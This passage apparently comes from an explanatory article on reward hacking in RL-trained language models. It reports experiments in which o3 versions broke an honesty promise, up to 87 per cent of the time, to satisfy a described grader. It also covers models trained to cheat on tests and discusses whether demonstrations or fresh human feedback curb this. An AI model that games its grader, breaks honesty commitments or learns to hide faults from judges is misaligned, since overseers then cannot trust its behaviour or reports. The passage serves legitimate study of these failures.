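The researchers then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The later versions changed their behaviour more to match what the grader was described as rewarding. In one task, a model could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest. A late version broke it 87 per cent of the time after training on documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 per cent of the time after training on documents in which the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures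 were 40 and 24 per cent.

Training a model to cheat on tests had a similar effect. For gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

The experiments used unreleased versions of o3, and the grader in the documents was an automatic one for code. The results therefore don't show that human scores produce the same tendency. But a reward model trained on human judgments is also a grader, and a model that can predict its scores could learn the same tendency. Højmark and colleagues expect the tendency to grow as developers do more reinforcement learning, because anticipating the grader works in almost every training task.

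### Whether demonstrations or fresh feedback protect the agent

Demonstrations can limit how far an agent goes in search of reward. Suppose the probabilities of answers A, B and C come from a model that copied human answers, and training includes a penalty for straying from that model. The trained model then gives each answer $z$ a probability of

$$\pi(z) \propto \pi_0(z)\, e^{\,r(z)/\lambda}$$

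where $\pi_0$ is the copy, $r$ is the predicted reward and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda = 0.02$, the average true quality is 0.85, slightly better than the best result from drawing several answers. With $\lambda = 0.005$, it falls to 0.55. The penalty works only if someone chooses its strength well, and the predicted reward can't tell them when they have made it too weak. A strong penalty also keeps the agent from finding good behaviour that nobody demonstrated.

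A designer can penalise behaviour on which the reward model is uncertain. The 2026 statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this as a way to reduce the incentive to exploit the model's errors. The penalty should help when uncertainty is high where the model's scores are wrong, but the model can also give a wrong score with high confidence.

Fresh feedback corrects the reward model itself, because a person who judges the agent's latest answers will soon see one that the reward model scores too highly and can mark it down. The Atari experiments by Ibarz and colleagues are the best evidence that this works, though the faults in those games were easy to see. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* tries to keep the reward model current by giving it information about the agent's internal activity, which looked different when the agent was exploiting the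 reward.

Fresh feedback is less promising against reward-seeking. A model that correctly predicts what its judge will reward gets the highest score, so the judge has nothing to correct. If the judge catches the model misbehaving, the model may learn only that this judge checks for that fault. Højmark and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which safety training generalized less well when the model was more aware of its graders. Demonstrations might help because copying a person doesn't involve a grader, but later reinforcement learning could still teach the model to look for one.

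To settle the question, researchers could start four groups of agents from the same network and the same reward model. One group would get no help, one would have a penalty for straying from demonstrations, one would get new human judgments, and one would get both. The three groups with help should use the same amount of human time. All four should train well past the point where the group without help starts to get worse, and people who supplied none of the training data should judge the results.

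If demonstrations only delay the problem, true performance in that group will peak later and then fall. If fresh judgments solve it, performance will level off. Some tasks should contain faults that are invisible in a short clip, because a judge who can't see a fault will keep rewarding it. With language models, the researchers could also apply the test by Højmark and colleagues before and after training. If a group's true performance held steady while its behaviour increasingly followed the grader, it would have avoided overoptimisation but not reward-seeking.
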